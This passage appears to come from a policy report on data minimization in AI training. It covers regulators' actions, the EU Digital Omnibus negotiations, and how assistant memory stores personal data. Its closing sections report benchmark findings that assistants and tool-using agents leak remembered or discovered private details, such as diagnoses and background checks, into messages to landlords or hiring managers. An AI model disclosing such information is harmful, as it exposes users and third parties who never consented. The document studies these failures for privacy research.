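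The ruling therefore does not establish that OpenAI's training was lawful. Even if the fine had stood, it would have settled little about minimization, because the Garante's main objection was that OpenAI had no proper legal basis, and that objection would apply to a corpus of any size. The temporary ban arguably achieved more than the fine, because it took effect at once and OpenAI changed its practices within weeks.

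### Ireland's supervision

Meta, LinkedIn, X and many other technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) takes the lead in regulating them under the GDPR. It mostly does so through supervision, which *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026) describes as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which the DPC tries to influence a product before the company starts processing data. Between 2021 and 2025, the DPC dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations, and the DPC counts data minimization among the areas where it secured significant improvements (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Transparency seems to have been the more common problem. It came up in 72% of the supervision decisions, according to *Ireland's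 DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026).

LinkedIn is the clearest public example of the Data Protection Commission (DPC) reducing the amount of data used for training. In March 2025, the company told the DPC that it planned to start training generative models on European members' data that November. The DPC reviewed the plan and raised objections. According to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), LinkedIn then agreed to use fewer kinds of personal data from a shorter period. It also improved its measures for excluding data from members under 18 and added filters for pages and groups where people might share sensitive information, such as those about trade unions.

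Several of these measures resemble those in the EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping. LinkedIn's case shows how a regulator can apply similar ideas to data a company already holds. Before training begins, when data is easy to leave out, the regulator can ask which categories and years the company needs. The DPC has not published how many years or what share of the data LinkedIn gave up, so outsiders can't tell whether the reduction was large.

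The DPC said that it had neither approved LinkedIn's training nor found it compliant, and that the changes made further intervention unnecessary "at present". LinkedIn had to evaluate its safeguards and report back within five months of starting the training. The DPC can still act later, but LinkedIn's members don't have an answer on whether the training is lawful.

Meta went through a similar process. In 2024 the DPC ordered the company to halt its AI tool over concerns about training on Facebook and Instagram users' data, according to Euronews (2025). Meta returned with a new plan in March 2025. Privacy Daily's *Early Engagement with Firms on AI Training Can Lower Privacy Risks* (2025) reports the DPC's view that such talks had led several companies to add safeguards before they began training in the EU. Meta and LinkedIn both had to introduce minimization measures, better transparency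 and protections for minors, according to *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The DPC has not found Meta's training compliant either.

X is the main exception to this cooperative approach. In 2024 the company turned on data sharing by default to use Europeans' posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI, and only later added a way to opt out. Kelly and O'Shea describe complaints that X had not explained its purposes well enough, was collecting more data than necessary, and may have been handling sensitive data without sufficient reason. The DPC went to Ireland's High Court in August 2024, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected from Europeans between early May and the start of August.

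In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' personal data to train generative models, according to the timeline in the DPC's *Annual Report 2025*. The DPC does not seem to have announced a decision by early December 2026. Supervision has not produced a binding Irish decision on whether a company may train a large language model on its users' public posts, but the inquiry eventually could.

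### A line around private messages

The DPC's firmest position so far concerns AI agents, systems that can act on a user's behalf. A user who connects an agent to an email or messaging account gives it access to some of their most private information. The agent can also read messages from other people, who probably don't know it exists.

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies, which it did not name, had planned to train models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) reports clear commitments from the companies that this training will not go ahead. The DPC calls such training a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users, and says the practice does not comply with the GDPR. Several companies also made commitments about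 special category data, such as health records in a connected app, but talks on that subject are continuing.

This position rules out training on private messages entirely, however few a company might use, whereas the DPC accepted LinkedIn's training on members' data as long as the company reduced the amount and let members opt out. An opt-out would not have worked well for private messages, because the user who connects the account can't consent for everyone who has written to it. Contextual integrity supports the same result, because when someone confides in a friend by email, the friend's decision to try an assistant does not make an AI developer an appropriate recipient.

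The commitments apply to training, so an agent may still read a message to summarize it. The DPC has said it will continue to assess the other data protection issues that agents raise. It has not published the commitments, so it is unclear how they would apply to a message that a user copies into an ordinary chat.

### Can a regulator order a company to delete a model?

Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a national authority can respond to unlawful training of a model by imposing a fine, temporarily restricting processing, or ordering the developer to erase the part of the dataset it processed unlawfully. If that is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, depending on the facts and on whether this would be proportionate. The authority may also consider whether the developer could fix the problem, for instance by retraining.

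Unlawful training can also weaken the legal case for later using a model that still contains personal data, though it does not automatically make every later use unlawful. If the same developer trains and deploys the model, the EDPB wants authorities to judge case by case whether the two stages have separate purposes and how far the unlawful training affects the deployment. A developer that relies on legitimate interest for deployment has to count the unlawful training against itself in the balancing test.

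No European authority seems to have ordered a developer to delete a large language model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete smaller models. One of its first such orders, in 2019, required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. In 2021 the FTC ordered the photo storage company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. It had accused the company of misleading people about its use of facial recognition and of keeping photos from deactivated accounts.

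In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without proper parental consent. The case also involved storage limitation, because the company had kept children's data longer than it reasonably needed. In 2023 the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images and the models built from them, after its facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

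As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have issued such an order against a large language model. It began investigating OpenAI in 2023, but no public order seems to have followed. One obstacle is that the United States has no general federal rule on data minimization, so the FTC usually has to show that a company deceived people or treated them unfairly. That is easier to show when a company breaks a promise to its own users, so a developer that trained on customers' chats after promising not to would be a more likely target than one that copied strangers' web pages.

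Deletion is also a poor remedy for frontier models. Everalbum had to delete models it had developed with users' photos "in whole or in part". If a regulator applied those words to a web-trained model, a single batch of wrongly obtained pages would require the developer to delete the whole model, along with anything else built from it. Deleting a facial recognition model trained mainly on misused photos takes away what the company gained by the misuse, but deleting a frontier model over a thousandth of its corpus would mostly destroy what the developer obtained in other ways. Regulators may be reluctant to impose such a severe penalty, which would make it a weaker deterrent.

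### Weak enforcement or effective steering?

By the time the Canadian regulators published their findings, OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both models had helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A developer could conclude that it should collect all the data it can, release the model, and add safeguards when a regulator objects, by which time it will be training the next model. Retiring a model also doesn't undo its influence, because OpenAI's fine-tuning data includes ChatGPT's answers as well as what users typed, so text from an old model can help shape a new one.

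Fines have not been much of a deterrent. Even if the Italian fine of €15 million had been upheld, it would have been only about 0.002% of the $730 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in early 2026. The DPC can impose much larger fines, and in 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million for transferring Europeans' data to China. It has not yet fined anyone for training a large language model on personal data.

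But a harsher penalty against a retired model would have done little for the people in the corpus. Deleting GPT-4 in 2026 would not have kept anyone's name out of the models people were using by then, whereas OpenAI says that it used its masking tool throughout the training of those newer models. Developers also normally train one model for the whole world, so a filter that Canadian regulators have pressed for can protect people in countries whose regulators did nothing. (Limits on a company's own users' data do not spread in this way. LinkedIn made its concessions for members in Europe.)

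Regulators have influenced companies most effectively when they intervened before training. LinkedIn narrowed its data before training began, and the companies building agents gave up using private messages, so models may never have to unlearn them. The Canadian regulators intervened after the data had been copied and used for training, so they had to settle for better safeguards for the next model. For scraped web text, that looks like weak enforcement of the rule against excessive collection, even if the new safeguards are worthwhile.

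Regulators also need to know what companies are doing in order to steer them. The federal commissioner accepted OpenAI's masking tool without inspecting it, and the DPC likewise depends heavily on documents that companies prepare. LinkedIn's evaluation was due in about April 2026, and OpenAI must send the Canadian regulators quarterly reports. If the regulators published figures from the evaluation or the reports, outsiders could begin to judge how much personal data these interventions have kept out of the models.

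## Are lawmakers relaxing or tightening the rules on training data?

European lawmakers are mostly moving to relax the rules, although they have not yet changed the GDPR. Irish regulators negotiated safeguards with LinkedIn and Meta without deciding whether the companies' training was lawful, and most EU governments now want to settle that question in the GDPR itself. Some American states have tightened the rules on what companies collect from their own customers but do not restrict the use of most public web text. Japan and South Korea have looked for ways to make training easier.

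The EU's changes come in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify digital law. One part amends the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems. These amendments have been in force since July 2026 and mainly postpone deadlines. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*, negotiators also restored a "strict necessity" standard for companies that use special category data to detect and correct bias. The other part, the one that matters for training corpora, would amend the GDPR and is still under negotiation.

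### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, it would let developers rely on legitimate interest to train AI models unless another EU or national law explicitly requires consent. Developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use. EAIF (2026) explained in comments on the proposal that the article also included extra safeguards, among them data minimization and a right to object that developers could not override. The draft required minimization both when developers select sources and when they train and test the model.

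The Commission's version would have strengthened the right to object. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people who object to processing based on legitimate interest must give reasons that relate to their own situation, and the controller can refuse if it shows compelling grounds to continue. Under the Commission's version, the woman who wrote about her multiple sclerosis would not have had to explain why she wanted her post left out.

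The Commission's second proposed change concerned special category data that ends up in a training corpus despite the developer's efforts to avoid it. The GDPR has no specific exception for this, so the EDPB has drawn on a case about search engines. The proposal would add an exception and require developers to remove such data or, failing that, keep it out of the model's answers.

The Commission's most disputed proposal was to narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not necessarily count as personal for an organization that could not identify the person, even if somebody else could. Since minimization applies only to personal data, this change would have exempted some datasets from the rule.

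The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor responded with a joint opinion in February 2026. They opposed the new definition and saw no need to name legitimate interest as a ground for training, according to conference slides titled *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. If lawmakers kept the AI provision anyway, the two bodies wanted it to clarify the balancing test and the right to object, and to require more transparency. The opinion is awkward for both supporters and opponents of the provision. The EDPB thought the provision unnecessary partly because developers can already rely on legitimate interest in some cases, which opponents tend to play down.

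### How the Council changed its mind

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, at first rejected the AI provision. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes a compromise text of 15 April 2026 that explicitly opposed Article 88c. But by 21 May, a new draft again suggested that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) points out that much of what survived at that stage had moved into recitals, explanatory passages that guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding as its articles are.

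Governments had expected to agree at the end of June. They took the item off the agenda after eight countries led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from AAVIT, a Czech industry association that welcomed the delay. Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and put the AI provision, now numbered 88bis, back among the articles.

Several governments disliked the proposed GDPR exception for AI. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify any use of real data and then to anonymize it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR is meant to be neutral between technologies. Latvia warned in its written comments, collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), that an exception for a single technology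 could fragment the law. That objection is serious because a statistician and an AI developer might do much the same thing with the same records, but only the AI developer could rely on the exception.

The Council agreed on its position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The campaign group noyb lists Germany among the supporters, but the two accounts may be compatible. Germany's main complaints concerned trade secrets and cookie rules, so its vote is weak evidence of its view on AI training.

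### What the Council's text would change

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes Article 88bis as allowing companies to rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system or model. The existing balancing test would remain because it is part of that legal ground. The Council added that safeguards and the Article 21 right to object apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground.

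| | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for training | Not named, but developers often use legitimate interest | Legitimate interest, named | Legitimate interest, named |
| Minimization | General rule | General rule, repeated among the AI safeguards | General rule |
| Right to object | Developer can refuse on compelling grounds | Developer cannot refuse | As today, but for every legal ground |
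| Leftover special category data | No specific exception | Exception with safeguards | Exception for data collected only incidentally |
| Definition of personal data | Broad | Narrower | Unchanged, with a new rule on coded data |

The Council's version adds very little to the current GDPR for companies that rely on legitimate interest, because the right to object in Article 21 already covers them. It also removes something from the Commission's proposal, even though the Council is often described as having added a right to object.

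The Commission's instruction to minimize data when selecting sources also seems to be gone. noyb's *AI* (2026) reports that the safeguards in Article 88bis amount to references to Article 21 and to Article 24, which requires controllers to take suitable technical and organizational measures. The general minimization rule in Article 5 of the GDPR still applies to AI developers, but a regulator disputing a developer's crawl would find a specific instruction easier to use.

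The exception for special category data is narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. According to Cornelißen, a company may not collect such data on purpose, and a corpus may contain it only as an incidental residue. A company that finds some must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

This exception should cover a stray mention of an illness on a gardening blog but not the multiple sclerosis forum. A developer that copied billions of pages could still argue that it never chose the forum and only collected the health data along with everything else. The EDPB expects developers to exclude websites that structurally contain certain kinds of data, which would be a good answer to that argument if courts read the exception the same way.

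### Coded data

The Council kept the existing definition of personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that the Commission's version "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

But part of the Commission's idea returns in a new Article 25a on pseudonymized data, which has codes or other substitutes in place of direct identifiers. Cornelißen explains that such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people in it, but would become personal again if that party passed it to someone who can. A company that processes the data on another's behalf would always remain under the GDPR. These rules largely follow the Court of Justice's reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*, the case about coded comments sent to Deloitte.

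For training data, Article 25a could matter as much as Article 88bis. Suppose the forum's operator replaces every member's name with a number, keeps the key and sells the archive to a developer. If the developer cannot identify the members, the archive is not personal data in its hands, so the developer has no duty to minimize it and would not need a legitimate interest.

That outcome would be reasonable for a table of blood test results, but much less so for forum posts, which can reveal who wrote them even without names. The Council wants the EDPB to explain what pseudonymization and anonymization require in practice, and much will depend on whether the board treats the contents of a message as a possible identifier.

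### Legal certainty or "digital expropriation"?

Supporters of the change argue that it would only confirm what developers already do. Meta and LinkedIn, for example, train on European users' data, but no decision has established that this is lawful, and national authorities have disagreed about what a model contains. A start-up choosing where to train its first model has to guess which authority's view will prevail. Large companies can afford years of talks with regulators, but a small one may leave Europe instead.

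In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* of May 2026, industry groups complained of overlapping and often contradictory rules and urged governments not to weaken the Omnibus. Aura Salla, one of the two members of the European Parliament in charge of its work on the package, thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

noyb, which the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded, calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". Its main point is about people who never had any dealings with an AI company. Someone who wrote on a social network fifteen years ago could not have agreed to, or even imagined, what a developer would now do with the post, and the Council would let the developer use it without asking. noyb also doubts that Europe's economy would benefit, because the companies with the most old data are mostly American.

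This last argument is a strong reply to the case for start-ups. A named legal ground would allow a small European company to use data but would not supply it, and Google and Meta already hold decades of data. Salla partly accepts the point, and has suggested raising European data in trade talks so that American companies would at least have to pay for it. The legal ground does help small companies use scraped web text, which anyone can collect.

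noyb goes too far when it says that processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful. The necessity and balancing tests would remain, and the new article most clearly settles only whether the interest is legitimate, which most developers could show anyway. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, puts the danger more carefully when it warns that the Commission's provision could be read as creating a "presumption of legality" for extensive reuse of data. If courts read it that way, a regulator would in effect have to prove that a developer's use was unnecessary or unfair, whereas today the developer has to justify it.

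EDRi also fears that the provision would weaken purpose limitation. A legal ground for training does not by itself make training compatible with a company's original purpose for collecting the data, so a social network wanting to train on old posts should still have to pass the compatibility test. Lawmakers could resolve much of the dispute by stating this requirement in the article.

The two readings could lead to different results for private messages. In December 2026 the Irish regulator said that training on messages extracted by AI agents did not comply with the GDPR. If Article 88bis only confirms that AI development can be a legitimate interest, the regulator could reach the same conclusion under the new law, because the people who wrote the messages never expected a developer to read them. If the article creates a presumption, the companies would have a new argument for training on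 the messages.

Teachers' unions have a similar worry about pupils. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) objects that the leaked Irish draft covered deployers, the organizations that use an AI system, as well as developers. Children rarely choose the software their school uses. Kitson's *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% of whom opposed letting organizations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the GDPR already allows some processing without consent, and respondents could oppose that too.

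Parliament has not yet settled its position and expects to do so in February 2027. Its other lead negotiator, the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand, rejects any compromise on data protection, and in October she and Salla were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Parliament can begin negotiations with the Council only after it settles its position, so every provision in the table could still change.

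### American states protect customers more than authors

Most American states with a general privacy law let a company collect the data it reasonably needs for the purposes it has disclosed, so a company can satisfy the rule partly by disclosing more purposes. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025 and applies to processing from April 2026, is stricter. It lets a company collect personal data only if this is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" for supplying or maintaining the particular product or service a consumer has asked for. A company may collect or process sensitive data, such as health information, only when strictly necessary for that product or service, even if the consumer consents.

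If a woman in Maryland asks an assistant about her divorce and the medication she takes for depression, the company needs both facts to answer her. It does not obviously need to train its next model on the medication, since it could answer her without doing so. The company might argue that training is part of "maintaining" the service, but that is hard to reconcile with "strictly necessary", and harder still if the model is built for other customers. If courts reject the argument, Maryland's rule would restrict training on chats more tightly than anything in the Digital Omnibus.

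Maryland's law would do little for the woman on the forum, because its definition of personal data excludes publicly available information, including anything a company reasonably believes a person has lawfully made public. California's privacy law has a similar exclusion, so its requirement that data use match consumers' reasonable expectations also has limited effect on web scraping. Both states largely accept the idea that "public is public", which conflicts with contextual integrity and which the GDPR does not adopt.

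A separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI since January 2026 to publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to train their systems. The summary must cover where the data came from, roughly how much there was, when it was collected, whether any of it was synthetic and whether it included personal information. The question about personal information is nearly useless for a model trained on the web, because the answer is always yes. A developer could comply with the law without reducing the amount of data it uses.

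The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, large developers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content, and say whether they used data from their own users. This is more informative, but a forum for patients may well be too small to make the list. Transparency laws help regulators and journalists ask better questions about whether developers need the data, but the limits on its use come from other laws.

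Federal lawmakers could override the states. The American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 bill, would have replaced most state privacy laws with a national minimization rule, but it stalled that summer. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for a federal framework that would override any that conflict with it. California's disclosure law, AB 2013, is a more natural target than Maryland's privacy act, which does not single out AI. xAI also sued over AB 2013 that month, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech.

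### Japan and South Korea

Japan's privacy law has never required consent for collecting ordinary personal data, provided a company states its purpose. It generally does require consent for collecting sensitive data and for passing personal data to another company. In January 2026 Japan's privacy regulator set out a plan to drop both requirements when the data is used only to produce statistics, which would include some AI development. Companies could collect sensitive data without consent under this exemption only if the data was already public. The plan also proposed financial penalties for serious violations.

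The comparison with statistics makes sense for a model that learns how patients in general describe fatigue, but not for one that can output a patient's name and illness. A Japanese developer relying on such an exception would therefore have a strong reason to prevent memorization, even though the exception does not require it to collect less data.

South Korea has relied more on case-by-case judgment. In guidance from July 2024, its Personal Information Protection Commission accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for training on public web data, if the use is necessary and passes a balancing of interests. In 2025 the commission backed an amendment that would let developers reuse personal data collected for other purposes if anonymized or pseudonymized data would not be good enough and the commission approved.

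The Korean amendment resembles what Spain asked for in the Council. It relaxes purpose limitation but requires developers to show, before training, that less intrusive data would not work. A regulator could hardly check this for every source in a web crawl, but it could for a hospital's records or a company's archive of customer calls.

### What would be left of minimization?

If Article 88bis becomes law and courts treat it as a confirmation of the existing test, minimization will be the main remaining limit on the size and contents of a training corpus. Developers and regulators would argue about necessity instead of whether training is a legitimate aim. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, finalized three weeks after the Council's vote, support this prediction. They keep the "just as effectively" standard for less intrusive alternatives, and controllers are to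 take the principles of Article 5(1), including minimization, into account when they apply it.

But regulators would be relying on a minimization rule that still has its old weaknesses. The "just as effectively" standard favors developers, and nobody has settled how much data a general-purpose model needs. A regulator could confidently reject private phone numbers and patients' names, as it can now, but would struggle to reject a trillion tokens of ordinary web text.

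The right to object would not fill the gap. Before training, a developer would struggle to show compelling grounds for keeping one person's text, because leaving out a single post hardly changes the model. After training, removal is expensive and unreliable, so the developer's grounds for refusing look much stronger. Most people whose data is in a web corpus would not learn about the training in time to object before it happens, if they learn about it at all.

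A named ground could also weaken minimization indirectly, by reducing the legal uncertainty that gives companies a reason to offer concessions. LinkedIn agreed to use fewer kinds of data from a shorter period while its legal position was uncertain. A company that could cite an article might offer less. Parliament could offset this with little burden on developers by restoring the Commission's wording on minimization in the selection of sources. A regulator would then have something definite to ask for before a crawl begins, when leaving data out is still easy.

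## What becomes of minimization when an assistant remembers its users?

Choosing sources carefully before a crawl doesn't limit the personal data that users supply after a model is finished. Assistants increasingly keep that data in agent memory from one conversation to the next. This is better than training on it in one respect, because the company can find an entry about a person and delete it. But the software may also show the model something private while the model is writing to someone else.

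### How an assistant remembers

To remember a user, a model picks out details from a conversation and writes them down as short statements, such as "The user has mild hypertension." The company stores these under the user's account, usually alongside the full chats. When the user asks something new, many systems search for the statements most relevant to the request and add them to the model's context. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler design that became popular once models could handle long prompts, in which the software puts all the statements at the start of every conversation.

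ChatGPT's memory depends less and less on what users ask it to keep. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026), the original 2024 version saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as the word "remember". Since April 2025, a background process called dreaming has also searched past chats for useful details. The newest version revises entries as time passes, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that the user went. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites research in which users had not asked for 96% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory.

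Besides chats, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources for memory, depending on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT may also include remembered details in a web search, for instance by adding someone's diet to a query about restaurants.

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has a memory summary that users can read and edit, and each project has a separate memory. Claude can also search past chats, and each search appears as a step in the conversation.

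### What a user can see and delete

OpenAI keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it. Deleting a fact completely can take several steps, because ChatGPT may hold it in several places. If a user mentions a diagnosis and ChatGPT saves it, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat. Deleting the chat doesn't remove the memory, and ChatGPT may learn the diagnosis again from the chat if only the memory is deleted. If the diagnosis is also in an uploaded file or a connected email account, the user has to deal with those too. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the subject but doesn't delete any information.

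Users also have to know what an assistant has stored about them. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary may leave things out. To find out how much memory pages omit, Jarin and colleagues tested five assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two people, with details in 83 categories ranging from age to mental health, and made the details unusual so that an assistant could not easily guess them. They mentioned these details in ordinary conversations, then compared what each memory page showed with what the assistant revealed when asked about each detail specifically. Afterward, they deleted everything and asked again.

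| Assistant | Shown on the memory page | Revealed by specific questions | Still revealed after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 17.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 10.4% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 2.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 15.4% |

The last column averages several kinds of test, so it is not a fraction of the column before it. The details that remained after deletion included histories of illness, drug use and self-harm. Delay may explain some of this, since OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems. The study also covers only two invented people, and companies often change their memory features. Even so, a user who relies on the memory page to decide what to delete will miss a good deal, except perhaps with Claude.

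### Why memory strains both principles

Data minimization depends on a purpose, and when an assistant saves a memory, nobody knows what it will be used for. A pizzeria may not keep a customer's data just because it might be useful one day, but that is the reason for giving an assistant memory. A company can state its purpose as "personalizing future answers", but that is about as vague as "improving user experience", which Biega and colleagues criticized in recommender systems.

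Memory is easier to justify than a web crawl because the person who supplies the data usually benefits from it. Someone who has told an assistant that she is vegetarian doesn't want to repeat it every time she asks for a recipe. OpenAI's own examples are similar, such as remembering a photographer's camera equipment. It is harder to justify keeping a fact that someone mentioned once to get one question answered. A company could reasonably treat these two kinds of fact differently, just as a developer can justify each category of training data separately.

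Contextual integrity is also hard to apply to memory because an assistant can combine information that people normally keep separate. People tell their doctor, their employer and their friends different things, but an assistant that helps with all of these relationships keeps everything in one store. Each disclosure to the assistant may have been appropriate, and moving a fact from one chat to another does not change who holds it. The violation occurs when the model uses the fact in something it writes to another person. Even harmless preferences can be inappropriate in such a message. *BenchPreS* tests whether models leave out remembered preferences that don't belong in messages to third parties, and reports that the models that follow preferences most faithfully also misapply them more.

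Memory also holds data about people who have never used the product. A user may ask for advice about a sister's divorce or a colleague's drinking, and a connected email account contains messages from everyone who has written to the user. The GDPR exempts people who keep notes about friends for purely personal reasons, but not a company that provides the means of keeping them. The sister has rights over what the company holds about her, but she has no account or memory page and probably doesn't know the entry exists. If she asked for a copy, the company would have to search other people's private memories for her name. The commitments on private messages that Ireland's regulator obtained cover training but don't address what an assistant may remember from those messages.

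### A letter to a landlord

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant in March how to cope with fatigue from multiple sclerosis. The software records in one entry that she has the disease and finds stairs difficult, and in another that her sister has lent her money for the rent. In September she asks the assistant to write a letter asking her landlord for another year's lease at the current rent. The software adds both entries to the prompt, and the model writes a warm, persuasive letter explaining that her illness would make moving hard and that her sister has been helping with the rent.

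Under minimization, the letter needs the address, the current rent and the length of the new lease, but neither of the remembered facts. Under contextual integrity, the recipient has changed from an assistant she consulted for advice to a landlord with an interest in how reliably she can pay. The transmission principle has changed too, since she shared the facts in confidence and the letter uses them in a negotiation. The sister is the subject of one of these flows and had no say in it.

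Suppose the tenant instead asks to move to a ground-floor apartment in the same building. Her difficulty with stairs is the reason for the request, so the letter should mention it, but it can say "a medical condition" without giving the diagnosis. A filter that blocked all health data would remove the reason from this letter, while one that let health data through to landlords would have allowed it in the first letter too. The sender, recipient, subject and type of information are the same in both cases, but the purpose differs. This supports Datta's argument that contextual integrity should treat purpose as a separate parameter.

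The tenant can catch the mistake if she reads the draft, but if she lets an agent send email for her, she may not see it until the landlord replies.

### What a 1% leak adds up to

Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance of including her diagnosis in any message where it doesn't belong. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 40 tasks is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^40 = 0.33

or one in three. Forty tasks might be a few weeks' use for someone who relies on an assistant for correspondence.

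Mireshghallah and colleagues measured this kind of accumulation. They invented ten people, with an average of 147 personal details each in memory, and gave models about 46 writing tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. They used GPT-5 to label which details each task needed and which were inappropriate, from the viewpoints of three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy. They kept only the labels on which all three viewpoints agreed, so the test covers fairly clear cases.

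A detail counts as a violation if the model states it in full in even one message where it is inappropriate. The benchmark also measures completeness, the average share of necessary details that a message includes. Without this measure, a model could score perfectly by revealing nothing.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. With five attempts at each task, GPT-4o leaked the fewest details, 14.8%, but included only 44.0% of the necessary ones. Qwen-3 32B included 57.6% and leaked 69.1%. GPT-5 did better than those two results would suggest, including 56.6% and leaking 25.1%. In one message to a landlord about lease terms, a model gave the date the state nursing board suspended the user's license.

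GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% when the researchers ran every task five times. If all details were equally likely to leak, five runs would have raised 9.6% to about 40%. The lower figure suggests that some details leak repeatedly while others almost never do, so the one-in-three calculation is a rough guide for any particular fact.

More cautious instructions made GPT-5 leak less, but it left out more of what the recipient needed. It often identified the right general subject but misjudged which details to include. In messages to a university's financial aid office, for example, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial details but leaked 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) studies whether grouping memories by subject helps. Grouping could keep a diagnosis out of a letter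 about rent, but would be less useful when the necessary and unnecessary details belong to the same group.

### Facts that no single chat contains

A company that checks each entry for sensitive content before saving it can still store entries that reveal something sensitive when combined, as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* In one example, a user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session, the user mentions a program code, and a later session includes a public directory in which the code stands for counseling at a named clinic. None of these records is sensitive alone, but together they show that the user is going to counseling at that clinic on that day. When the user asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent may reveal this.

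Their benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases of this kind. The researchers ran six memory systems with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and had it do each task three times. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of the three answers stated the whole connection, including the person, the service, the place and the date. None of the tasks required the model to state this connection.

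The memory systems disclosed the connection in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, compared with 22.9% when the model received the complete chats. The reduction was partly accidental, because some memory systems failed to save or retrieve all the pieces.

The systems completed only 13.5% to 20.1% of the tasks, compared with 12.8% when the model had no history. Such low scores make it hard to judge how useful the memories were. Some tasks count as complete only if the answer leaves out unrelated personal information, so the completion score partly measures privacy.

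### When the assistant can act

Agents that use tools find personal data for themselves, in inboxes, calendars and shared documents. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AgentCIScope with 936 tasks in 11 workplace and personal applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. An agent fails the privacy test if any protected detail reaches an outside person who should not have it. In one example, a recruiter asks an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a job applicant, who has had no dealings with the agent. The agent finds a background check and includes sensitive information from it in the update.

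The 12 agents completed between 93.8% and 99.3% of the tasks, but leaked something in 32.5% to 94.4% of them. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own software, but leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in another framework, OpenClaw. The agents leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7% of the time. They seem better at recognizing data that looks secret than at judging whether ordinary data is appropriate to share with a particular recipient.

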